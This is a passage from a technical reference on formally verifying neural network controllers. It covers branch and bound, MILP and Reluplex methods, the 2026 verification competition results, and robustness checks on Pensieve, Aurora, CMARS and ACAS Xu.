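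The bound has shrunk from 3.2 to 0.7 because x and s stayed in the formula to the end, where most of x cancels. It is still too loose to prove a limit of 0.25. The remaining error comes entirely from undecided neurons, and there are fewer of them over a smaller range.

### Branch and bound

Between x = 0.1 and x = 0.4, the perturbed reading stays between 0 and 0.5, so each neuron is either always on or always off. The formula then reduces exactly to D = 2s, which is at most 0.2 in size. Between 0.6 and 1, all four neurons are on and D is exactly zero. Only the intervals from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.4 to 0.6 are left.

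Branch and bound repeats this idea mechanically. The verifier computes bounds for a box, drops the box if they prove the property, and otherwise cuts it in two and tries again. Here is the whole proof, with the best choice of α in each row:

| x | s | Computed range of D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.267 | split |
| 0 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0 | −0.2 to 0.1 | proved |
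| 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | proved |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | proved |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.2 | split |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.1 to 0 | −0.267 to 0.1 | split |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.1 to −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.05 | proved |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.05 to 0 | −0.18 to 0.1 | proved |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.133 to 0.2 | proved |
| 0.6 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 | proved |

Seven boxes cover the range. The number needed depends on how close the permitted change is to the largest change that actually occurs. If the permitted change were 0.21 instead of 0.25, the property would still hold, but the box in the row with −0.24 would fail the check and would have to be split further.

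How much a cut tightens the bound also depends on which input is cut. The simplest rule halves the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually prefer to halve the input with the largest product of absolute coefficient and width in the linear bound. In the first row of the table, the upper bound is −(2/3)x + (4/3)s + 2/15. The products are 0.067 for x and 0.267 for s, so the verifier cuts s. This rule only estimates which cut will tighten the bound most, and the estimate is sometimes poor.

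A verifier can also split on a neuron by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Between 0.4 and 0.6, only h₂ and h₂′ are undecided, which makes four cases. When h₂ is on and h₂′ is off, D = 2s + 2x − 1, which could reach 0.4 over the box alone. But h₂′ is off only if 2x + 2s − 1 ≤ 0, and the left side is D, so D cannot be positive. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to multipliers that bring such conditions into the linear bound. Without them, the verifier would lose much of the information it gains from splitting on neurons.

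### Integer programming and Reluplex

An older approach hands the exact network to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) deals with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. An undecided ReLU takes one extra variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ hi·a,  h ≤ z − lo(1 − a).

With a = 1 the constraints force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. The example needs three such variables over the full range. Five of their eight combinations can occur, and |D| is at most 0.2 in each, so the solver reports that no violation exists. If a can take fractional values, the solver obtains the same ±0.7 as the best linear bound. It closes the gap by branching on the values of a, so it also uses branch and bound. Good values of lo and hi matter here as well, and on smaller networks α,β-CROWN combines this encoding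 with its own neuron bounds.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for values that satisfy a mix of logical and arithmetic conditions. Ordinary SMT solvers split each ReLU into two cases, active and inactive, and may have to check every combination. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of this splitting by extending the simplex method, the classic procedure for systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts from an assignment that violates some of the variables' bounds and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex also temporarily allows a neuron's input z and output h to violate h = max(0, z), and fixes those violations in the same way.

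To look for a violation in the example, Reluplex adds the condition D ≥ 0.25. One possible run starts with everything at zero and raises h₁′ to 0.25. Now h₁′ no longer matches its input, 2x + 2s, so the input must rise to 0.25 too. Since s can contribute at most 0.2 of that, x must rise to at least 0.025. But x feeds both copies, so h₁ rises to at least 0.05 and D falls back to 0.2 or less. Further repairs fail for the same reason. In the experiments, Reluplex repaired a neuron's input-output pair five times before splitting the neuron into its on and off cases. Each case is a linear problem, and in this example none has a solution.

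Splitting cases late let Reluplex solve many more queries than existing tools. Katz and colleagues compared it with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks. With a limit of four hours per query, Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. Gurobi solved three within about a second, but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Two of the SMT solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none.

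Katz and other researchers released a successor, Marabou, in 2019. It uses the same search but also supports other piecewise-linear activations, uses the network's layer structure to tighten bounds before and during the search, and can split a query into parts that run in parallel.

### What NP-completeness means

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Part of this result is that a computer can confirm a violation quickly, because once it is given a list of which neurons are on, it only has to solve a linear problem.

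The problem is also as hard as any with that feature. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this clause is true and 0 if it is false. For a between 0 and 1, the expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. A network built from such parts has an input with the required outputs only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no program can do that.

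The theorem covers the worst case, so it can't be used to predict how hard a given controller is to verify. The annual competition for verifiers includes 100 networks built from random puzzles in this way, with up to 100 inputs each. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them in 2026. The computation needed to verify a particular controller depends mostly on two numbers.

The first is the number of undecided neurons, because n of them have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so in principle it has up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the neurons, the tightened bounds decided all the others. On the first of their ten properties, Reluplex made an average of 37,000 splits per network, took 2.7 hours, and left four of 45 networks undecided. In 2026, a verifier called PyRAT proved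 the same property on all 45 in under three seconds each, not counting start-up. Faster hardware explains part of the speedup.

A wider operating range and a larger noise bound both leave more neurons undecided. Rewriting a network can also add undecided neurons without changing the function it computes. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter does this, which makes the same property harder to prove. A noise property doubles the number of undecided neurons from n to 2n because it involves two copies of every neuron, so the number of possible on/off combinations grows from 2ⁿ to its square.

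The second number is the input dimension, which matters when the verifier splits the input range into boxes. Halving the range of each of five inputs makes 32 boxes. A robustness query on Aurora, the congestion controller, has 18 free variables (nine readings and nine errors), so halving each range makes 262,144 boxes, and halving each again makes about 7 × 10¹⁰. For Pensieve's 50 variables, halving each range once makes about 10¹⁵ boxes. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at a time. That is enough for five inputs, but no hardware can handle 50 unless a few of them account for most of the change in the action.

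### The usual order of work

Most tools therefore don't start with the computationally intensive step. Li and colleagues describe a sequence of steps for control problems, and many of the competition's entrants follow it too.

First, the verifier searches for a counterexample. It starts from many random inputs, follows the gradient towards a violation, and moves each point back into the allowed range after every step. In the example, a start at x = 0.3 has D = 2s, so the search pushes s to 0.1 and stops at a change of 0.2. A start at x = 0.8 has no gradient and never moves, which is why the search needs many starting points. If the permitted change were 0.15, the start at x = 0.3 would give a counterexample. With the actual limit of 0.25, the search finds none, and the property is still neither proved nor disproved.

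The verifier next computes linear bounds over the whole range in a single pass. If the result is inconclusive, branch and bound starts from the neuron bounds computed in that pass. As it splits the range into smaller boxes, the verifier also searches them for counterexamples, since a violation is easier to find in a small box.

SuperSimple, a baseline by Konstantin Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition, performs the search and the single pass but never splits, so its results show how much can be done without splitting. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for the winner. That is about 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and got 14 answers wrong, but the gap between the two percentages is too large for those factors to explain. A controller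 that passes only the search and the single pass has been well tested, but a proof usually requires splitting.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has run every year since 2020. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, ten of which used a graphics processor. The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Whoever proposed a benchmark set a time limit for each of its problems, and these limits normally added up to at most six hours. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

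α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, followed by Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). Fifth place went to NNV with 1,150. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT also took the first three places in a smaller second track. Vibecheck was a new entrant. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and it gave no answer that the organisers marked as wrong.

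The table gives the number of problems each tool solved on control-related benchmarks. A dash means the published results list no score for that tool.

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision advice) | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 92 |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU (quadrotor stability) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – |
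| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems, including video bitrate) | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 | 26 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | – | – |

The leading tools now perform about equally well on ACAS Xu, and an engineer can expect an answer within minutes for networks of that size. The cersyve problems are small, with two to six inputs and a few thousand weights, but the property has to hold over the whole bounded state space. Of the 12 properties, six are true and six are false. SuperSimple found violations of all six false properties but proved none of the true ones. On the quadrotor benchmark, which has only six inputs, two tools solved every problem, and the next best solved nine, all by finding counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed that benchmark and had worked on the same kind of problem before, so some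 of the tool's lead there may come from familiarity.

The ranking is an imperfect guide for choosing a tool. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, note that teams in the early competitions could tune their tools to each benchmark, and that a tool's performance can vary greatly with its settings. The organisers still list reducing this tuning as a future improvement. An engineer with a new controller starts without tuned settings and may see worse results.

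Points do not measure soundness either. SobolBox only samples the network and optimises from the best samples, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound. It still earned points for 115 of them on ACAS Xu because they happened to be right. On the cruise-control problems, one tool proved 34 properties and two others found 17 counterexamples. These 51 answers covered only 50 problems, so tools earned points for opposite verdicts on at least one problem. The rules allow this when the outcome depends on rounding.

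### Several copies in one query

The interval calculation failed partly because it treated the two copies as strangers. A query in VNN-LIB 2.0 can state how they are related. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the example looks like this:

```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output U float32 [1]))
(declare-network copy
  (equal-to policy)
  (declare-input XS float32 [1])
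  (declare-output US float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= (- XS[0] X[0]) 0.1)
             (>= (- XS[0] X[0]) -0.1)))
(assert (or (> (- US[0] U[0]) 0.25)
            (< (- US[0] U[0]) -0.25)))
```

The second assertion is the noise bound, and the third describes a violation. Version 1.0 could not express linear relations of this kind, as Ladner and colleagues explain, so engineers built them into the network instead. For example, the designers of the taxiing benchmark added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, because their property relates the two.

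The "equal-to" line lets a solver compute neuron bounds once, for readings between −0.1 and 1.1, and use them for both copies, since the original reading lies in that range too. Roy and colleagues expect this sharing to improve efficiency drastically but report no measurements. A related declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers two networks with the same structure and different weights. An engineer can use it to check that a retrained or compressed policy still acts like the old one.

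The first competition results are encouraging for that second use. On 50 problems that compare pairs of ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted four, while PyRAT, Vibecheck and CORA solved 40, 38 and 32. The monotonicity benchmark is less informative because all 50 of its properties are false. Four tools found a counterexample to each, so the search works on two linked copies, but the benchmark does not test whether any tool can prove a true monotonicity property of that size.

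### Which method fits which network

Linear bounds combined with splitting the input range are the natural first choice for a ReLU policy with up to about ten free variables, counting both the readings and their errors. The ACAS Xu and cersyve results both support this.

With dozens of inputs, splitting the input range becomes impractical, and it is better to split on neurons. PyRAT similarly splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. The difficulty then depends mainly on how many neurons are still undecided after the first pass of bounds, which a verifier can report within seconds. MILP with tight neuron bounds or a Marabou-style SMT search will often finish if there are a few dozen, but if there are thousands, the engineer will probably have to narrow the range or the noise bound first.

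The MILP encoding above and the original Reluplex require piecewise-linear activations, so they can't handle Aurora's hyperbolic tangent or the InnoCube satellite's SiLU. Linear bounds work for these smooth functions because they only need a line above and a line below the curve. α,β-CROWN has such bounds for the hyperbolic tangent, and for the sigmoid and multiplication, which together make up SiLU.

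Interval bounds alone are rarely enough to prove a noise property, but they are useful inside other methods. The entrant Agate combined them with input splitting and proved 85 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. SuperSimple, which used better bounds but no splitting, proved 54. Splitting the input can therefore make up for crude bounds when the network is very small.

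## What the checks found in streaming, wireless and congestion controllers

Researchers have checked the streaming controller Pensieve and the congestion controller Aurora several times since 2019, when Kazak, Barrett and colleagues made a first attempt in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*. The early checks fixed most of the inputs or held them close to an extreme. A 2026 study added the wireless controller CMARS and searched wide ranges of inputs, so its results are the most direct evidence so far on how such controllers react to small errors.

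### Pensieve at two fixed inputs

In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021), Dethise, Canini and Narodytska looked for the smallest input error that changes the bitrate Pensieve chooses, measured as a fraction of each input's range. They wrote Pensieve's network, which has about 110,000 weights, as a mixed-integer program and used CPLEX, a commercial solver, to search for errors around two concrete inputs. One input described a steady connection with an average buffer, and the other was a recorded moment when the policy gave several bitrates a high probability.

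When every input could be wrong at once, an error of 8.1% changed the decision in the steady case and 4.2% in the uncertain one. When only the buffer level could be wrong, the decision changed at errors of 33.5% and 14%, respectively. The searches took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes. All four thresholds are well above the 1% error in the 2026 study, but they apply to only two input points, and that study found others where a 1% error is enough to change the decision.

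Dethise and colleagues also proved that if the last four throughput readings are all 1,200 kilobits per second, Pensieve never gives the 1,200-kilobit option its highest score, whatever the other inputs are. Pensieve had rarely chosen that bitrate in earlier tests. Their version picks at random in proportion to its probabilities, so it still chooses that option occasionally. A player that always took the top-scoring option would never choose it after such readings, although it matches the measured speed exactly.

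The method is harder to apply to RL-Cache, a policy that decides which objects a content server stores. Its activation function contains an exponential, so Dethise and colleagues replaced it with a shifted ReLU. They report that the difference is generally too small to change the output, but a proof about the replacement network applies only approximately to the original.

### Several decisions in a row

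Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, used a tool called whiRL to check sequences of decisions rather than single ones. whiRL chains k copies of the network, one for each decision, and gives the chain to Marabou. Each copy receives the previous copy's history, moved back by one place, plus one new entry. This technique, called bounded model checking, finds violations within k steps but does not check longer runs.

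For Aurora, the new entry can take any value in the stated range. The model contains no link, queue or competing traffic, so a violation is a sequence of readings that would make the policy respond wrongly, but a real path might not produce it. An "excellent" path has a delay within 1% of the minimum and loses no packets. "Heavy loss" means the sender transmits at least two packets for each one that arrives, while the delay stays near the minimum.

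The third system in the table, DeepRM, assigns processors and memory to jobs in a computing cluster. The last column gives the results of whiRL 2.0, which Amir and colleagues published the same year.

| Controller | Requirement | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Eventually speed up on an excellent path | Violated (2 steps) | Proved |
| Aurora | Slow down at once under heavy loss | Violated (1 step) | – |
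| Aurora | Eventually slow down under lasting heavy loss | No violation in 8 steps | Proved |
| Pensieve | Leave the lowest bitrate when downloads are fast | Violated (2 to 8 steps) | – |
| Pensieve | Avoid high bitrates when downloads are slow | No violation in 8 steps | Proved under assumptions |
| DeepRM | Start a small job when resources are free | Proved | Proved |
| DeepRM | Wait when no resources are free | Violated | Always violated |

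In the longest Pensieve violation, the policy streams all but the first segment of a 36-second video at the lowest bitrate, although every download is fast. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the training reward penalised stalls so heavily that the policy learned to be too cautious. That would also explain why the opposite requirement held.

whiRL 2.0 can prove statements about runs of any length. It uses k-induction, which searches for k consecutive bad decisions starting from any state at all. If there are none, no run can contain such a sequence, however long it is. For Aurora under heavy loss, the search came up empty at k = 5 after about 4.5 hours, so at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers the rate. On an excellent path it came up empty at k = 2 within seconds, so at least one of any two raises it. Neither proof limits the size of the changes. A policy that alternates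 between raising the rate by 0.1% and lowering it by 2% would satisfy the second statement while its rate kept falling.

The second proof contradicts the first whiRL paper, which reports that on an excellent path Aurora can cycle between two states, lowering its rate each time until it reaches the minimum and stays there. The two results cannot both be true of the same network and requirement, so the papers probably checked differently trained networks. Eliyahu and colleagues had replaced Aurora's hyperbolic tangents with ReLUs and retrained it, and they warn that their negative results depend on the data and duration of training. Even when Amir and colleagues trained several Aurora networks on the same data to a similar reward, the networks handled heavy loss differently. Some failed when the highest loss reading was at least twice the lowest, while for others only the absolute level mattered.

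For Pensieve, the proof assumes that each recent segment took between 4 and 15 seconds to download, in steps of 0.1 seconds, and it rules out only the highest bitrate. For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues proved that when the queue holds identical jobs, starting job 2 scores higher than waiting for any values of the resource readings. The policy therefore starts a job whether or not resources are free, and a check of only the first DeepRM requirement would have passed.

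### Wide ranges with a noise bound

Zangooei and colleagues replaced these hand-picked situations with the robustness and monotonicity properties defined earlier. Their framework, diffRL, generates the queries and sends each to up to three engines: Marabou, Gurobi (with the integer encoding) and α,β-CROWN. Each engine has 600 seconds per query, and ε is 0.01. They ran the experiments on a server with a 2.4 GHz processor and mention no graphics processor. α,β-CROWN benefits greatly from one, so the comparison may understate its performance.

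The Pensieve checks used two trained networks, one with 128 units per layer (896 neurons across all hidden layers) and one with 64 (448 neurons). Both were saved at six points in training, from the random starting weights to 150,000 steps, and each saved version was checked at five levels of coverage. The main property was monotonicity in measured throughput, which took six queries per check, or 180 per network.

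The engines answered most queries at 60% to 80% coverage, but left more of them unknown as coverage approached 100%. The smaller network had about 45% fewer unknowns than the larger one, and the two earned nearly identical rewards throughout training. A smaller network is therefore worth trying first, since the extra neurons seem to have added verification work without improving the reward. Fewer unknowns do not mean the smaller network is safer, because an answer can also be a counterexample.

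Training did not steadily improve safety. In the larger network, violations were common early on and became rarer, but some queries that the engines had proved safe at one checkpoint were unsafe at a later one. Every weight update changes the function, so an earlier proof does not apply to the new weights. Eliyahu and colleagues had found more stable results in 2021. The requirements that their final Aurora network met already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never held. However, they checked only a few extreme situations, while the 2026 study checked many more cases and so had more chances to find a property that held and later failed.

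Even the fully trained networks failed some checks. At 80% coverage, Zangooei and colleagues found a counterexample in both networks to one of the six buffer queries, in which a slightly fuller buffer lowers the bitrate by at least three levels. Each network also failed two of the 12 robustness queries. These failures probably overlap. A buffer counterexample changes one input by at most 0.01, so the same pair of inputs also violates robustness, once in each order. All three failed queries could therefore come from a single boundary between two distant bitrates.

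A query can also be "safe" merely because the policy never selects one of the query's two bitrates anywhere in the range. The 1,200-kilobit option shows that the policy can leave a bitrate unselected in at least part of the range.

### CMARS: from 3 units to 29

Zangooei and colleagues checked four CMARS policies. Each policy receives 19 readings, has two or three layers of 32 neurons, and has 15 or 30 possible allocations.

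In the policy with two layers and 30 allocations, an error of 0.001, a tenth of the noise bound, moves the allocation from 3 units to 29. The readings correspond to an ordinary situation, a quiet cell with little traffic, few active devices and no recent breach of the service agreement, so the policy gives almost all the capacity to users who barely need it.

Gurobi decided all 210 robustness queries for this policy, proving 208 and finding two violations. One violation must be the jump between 3 and 29, and the other is almost certainly the same jump in reverse. If so, an error of 0.01 cannot cause any other change of 16 units or more in the range checked. Random testing would probably miss such an isolated boundary.

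The two-layer policy with 15 allocations failed 14 of its 56 robustness queries. In one counterexample, with queues about half full, the allocation drops from 9 units to 1. The score of the 9-unit option falls from 0.705 to −0.018, so the drop does not come from two nearly equal scores switching order. The scores are steep here, since 19 readings that each move by at most 0.01 can produce a fall of 0.723 only if the average slope is about 3.8 per reading. The 8-unit drop exactly equals the tolerance, so it counts as a violation only under the stricter rule the checks used, which requires changes to stay below the tolerance.

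Adding a third layer made the 15-allocation policy much worse. Marabou alone found violations in 41 of the policy's 56 robustness queries, and no engine proved any of the 56 safe. The deeper 30-allocation policy had at least four violations, compared with two for the shallower one, and Gurobi left 17 queries undecided. Zangooei and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are not necessarily safer. The results cover only one trained policy of each kind, so the large gap at 15 allocations could be partly due to chance in training, but they still show that a deeper network can't be trusted without a check.

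### Aurora and its random actions

The Aurora network in the 2026 study is larger than the original, with three layers of 128 units, and uses ReLUs instead of hyperbolic tangents. All three properties forbid reversals in which a small change in the readings turns a clear increase in the sending rate into a clear decrease. One property covers rises in the acknowledgement ratio, and another covers falls in the delay ratio. The robustness property covers changes to every reading in either direction, and also forbids the opposite reversal.

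With each reading limited to the middle 70% of its range, all three engines proved all three properties. Over the full range, Gurobi found a counterexample to each property, and the other two engines ran out of time. Each counterexample must start from an input with at least one reading in the outermost 15% at either end of its range, because the 70% proof excludes the rest. Reporting only the 70% result would therefore omit the region where the policy fails. That region probably includes the idle, loss-free paths described earlier and the "excellent" conditions in which the first version of whiRL found Aurora slowing down.

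What a violation means for the sending rate depends on how Aurora picks its action. The action is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and the network sets only the mean. In a violation, the mean is at least μ in one copy and at most −μ in the other, with μ = σ/2 = 0.25. If the two draws are independent, the chance that the first action is positive and the second negative is at least

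Φ(μ/σ)² = Φ(0.5)² ≈ 0.691² ≈ 0.48,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The paper gives the result as about 40%, but its own formula gives 48%. To get 40%, μ would have to be about 0.17.

The random draws would cause some reversals even with perfect measurements. If the mean is 0.25 in both copies, the chance of an increase followed by a decrease is 0.691 × 0.309, or about 21%. The mildest violation raises that chance to 48%. If the deployed software uses the mean directly, the same violation always causes a reversal. To flag only near-certain reversals of a randomised policy, an engineer can solve the formula for μ. A 90% chance of a reversal requires a mean of at least 0.82 in one copy and at most −0.82 in the other.

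### Why one engine was not enough

The engines had different strengths on the same queries. The table gives the robustness results for three of the CMARS policies. The remaining queries ended in "unknown".

| CMARS policy | Queries | Gurobi | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 15 allocations | 56 | 42 proved, 14 violated | 12 proved, 13 violated | 38 proved, 10 violated |
| 3 layers, 15 allocations | 56 | 0 proved, 24 violated | 0 proved, 41 violated | 0 proved, 17 violated |
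| 3 layers, 30 allocations | 210 | 189 proved, 4 violated | 169 proved, 4 violated | 186 proved, 2 violated |

(The paper's text has α,β-CROWN finishing every query on the last policy, but its chart shows 22 unknowns. The table follows the chart.)

Gurobi was the only engine that decided every query on the two-layer policies, while Marabou left 31 undecided on the 15-allocation one. These networks have only 64 hidden neurons per copy, and quickly computing bounds beforehand settles some of them, so few on-off choices remain. With a third layer, Gurobi began to time out. Marabou then found far more violations in the 15-allocation policy, so an engineer who had used only Gurobi would have underestimated how bad that policy is. However, Marabou proved fewer queries safe than Gurobi did in the three-layer 30-allocation policy.

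α,β-CROWN worked best when it split the input range, which is surprising for queries with up to 38 free variables. Zangooei and colleagues had modified the tool to use the conditions on the outputs as well. A query about the jump from 3 units to 29 concerns only inputs for which those two options win, and this requirement narrows the possible values of the neurons before any splitting. It also lets the tool discard many boxes early.

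In about 60% of the resolved queries for Pensieve's larger network, one of the two engines found an answer and the other timed out. For the smaller network, this happened in about 35%. Using either engine alone would have missed, on average, 30% of the answers for the larger network. Marabou was not used because it does not support the way Pensieve's network splits its input into separate groups.

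Running several engines takes more computing time, but a proof from any sound engine settles a query, and so does a counterexample that the real policy reproduces. The robustness queries are also symmetric, so the 14 violations in the first row of the table are most likely seven jumps, each counted in both directions. Marabou's 13 would then include all seven jumps, and reversing its counterexamples would supply the missing violation without another search.

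### Throughput, stalls and stability

All the diffRL results concern a single decision, whereas the quantities that matter to users, such as stalls, build up over many decisions. Any constant streaming policy would pass every Pensieve check, including one that always picks 4,300 kilobits per second. On a connection of 2,000 kilobits per second, that policy would take 8.6 seconds to download a four-second segment. The buffer would lose 4.6 seconds per segment, so a 20-second buffer would run out during the fourth download and the video would stall. Conversely, a policy with a proven violation might lower the bitrate by three levels for one segment and then recover, in which case the viewer would see four seconds of poorer picture.

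The checks also don't measure throughput. Suppose Aurora's mean output is −0.25 for every input and the software uses the mean directly. The policy passes all three checks because it never reverses direction. But with Aurora's original scaling, each decision divides the sending rate by 1.00625, so after 100 decisions the rate has fallen to about 54% of its starting value. If noise instead makes the output alternate between 0.25 and −0.25, the policy fails the robustness check, but each decrease exactly cancels the increase before it, and the rate stays within 0.7% of its starting value.

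Stability depends on how the network path responds to the controller's decisions. The one-step queries do not model the path, so they cannot show whether a reversed decision corrects itself at the next reading or starts a growing oscillation. The chained copies in whiRL come closer, but their readings can still change independently of the sending rate.

In *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior*, Arun, Arashloo and colleagues (2021) study how hand-written congestion controllers behave on network paths. They point out that congestion control has often produced unexpected behaviour on real paths that never appeared in simulation. To look for such behaviour in a learned controller, a verifier needs a model of the path's capacity, queue and delay, and must follow the policy and the path together from one decision to the next.

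## Checking the closed loop over a fixed time

A policy can produce a reasonable action for every reading and still drive the plant into an unsafe state, because safety depends on where the whole sequence of actions leads. The clearest example is ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that has been a verification benchmark since 2017.

### ACAS Xu: from single advisories to whole encounters

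ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft (the ownship) how to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Researchers then compressed the table into 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Once a second, the system selects a network based on its previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are at the same altitude. The network picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

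Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. They proved that all 42 networks tested for one property never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. They also proved four properties of individual networks, such as that one advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another network should either continue a weak left turn or advise "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. All of these results concern a single execution of a single network. They left it to later work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

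Bak and Tran (2022) checked this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, under conditions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A collision means the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.

The search runs backwards from the collisions. It divides all collision states into 1.27 million small pieces and computes where the aircraft must have been one second before each. It keeps only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision, then repeats the step. If no earlier states remain, nothing leads to that piece. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is outside the system's range, it has found an encounter that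 starts normally and ends in a collision.

Running a network backwards is hard, so Bak and Tran round the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. One forward run then gives the advisory for a whole grid cell. Because rounding changes the system slightly, they replay each collision they find on the original networks and refine the grid if the collision does not recur.

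The search found real collisions within a minute. In one of them, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and a much faster intruder comes from behind, on a line that the ownship has already left. If both flew straight on, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. But the networks advise right turns for almost the whole encounter, which bring the ownship back into the intruder's path. After about a minute, the two are 254 feet apart. Proving that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in some situation would not rule out this failure, because the turns themselves cause the collision.

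In another encounter, the advice switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The intruder's direction barely changes, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. A tiny measurement error near that angle would cause the same jump.

Earlier simulations with uncertain sensing and control estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000, but they could not be used to tell whether the uncertainty or the system itself caused the near collisions. Bak and Tran's counterexamples occur with perfect sensors. Random simulation under the same ideal conditions finds few of them. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, an average of 17 per batch ended in a collision when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, the average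 was 0.07 per batch, or about one collision in 21 million encounters.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower range of ownship speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof, which took 32 minutes, covers the system with rounded inputs, so it applies to a real aircraft only if the onboard software rounds them in the same way. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks.

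### Reach-avoid requirements

A reach-avoid requirement says that the loop must reach a goal set G within a fixed number of steps T and must not enter an unsafe set A on the way. Let Rₜ(X) be the set of all states that are possible t steps after a start in X. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, define the two parts for a set of start states I as follows:

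reach: for every x in I there is a t ≤ T such that Rₜ({x}) lies inside G;

avoid: for every t ≤ T, Rₜ(I) and A have no state in common.

Many requirements have only one part. ACAS Xu only has to avoid collisions, while a parking controller might only have to reach a space. For the reach part, different start states may arrive at different times, but all disturbances from one start state must lead into G at the same time. A loop that always passes through G, but does so a second earlier or later depending on the disturbance, therefore fails.

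Computing Rₜ exactly is usually impossible. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation of Rₜ. If this set overlaps A, the verdict is "unknown" until someone finds a real trajectory that enters A.

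### Forward reachability

Forward reachability computes these sets one control step at a time:

1. Widen the current set of states by the noise bound, which gives all possible readings.
2. Bound the policy's actions over those readings, using the methods for a network by itself.
3. Bound all the states that the plant can pass through while it carries out the action, and check that none of them is unsafe.
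4. Bound the states at the end of the control step, and start again from that set.

Kresse and colleagues compute steps 3 and 4 as two separate sets. This closes the gap between checks that remains in Bak and Tran's proof.

In the noisy loop from the start of this reference, the plant is next x = 1.1x + u, the policy is u = −0.6(x + v), the error v is at most 0.1 in size, and x starts between 0.9 and 1.1. The readings x + v then lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so the action u lies between −0.72 and −0.48. The term 1.1x lies between 0.99 and 1.21. Adding these two ranges puts the next state between 0.27 and 0.73, which widens the range from 0.20 to 0.46 in one step.

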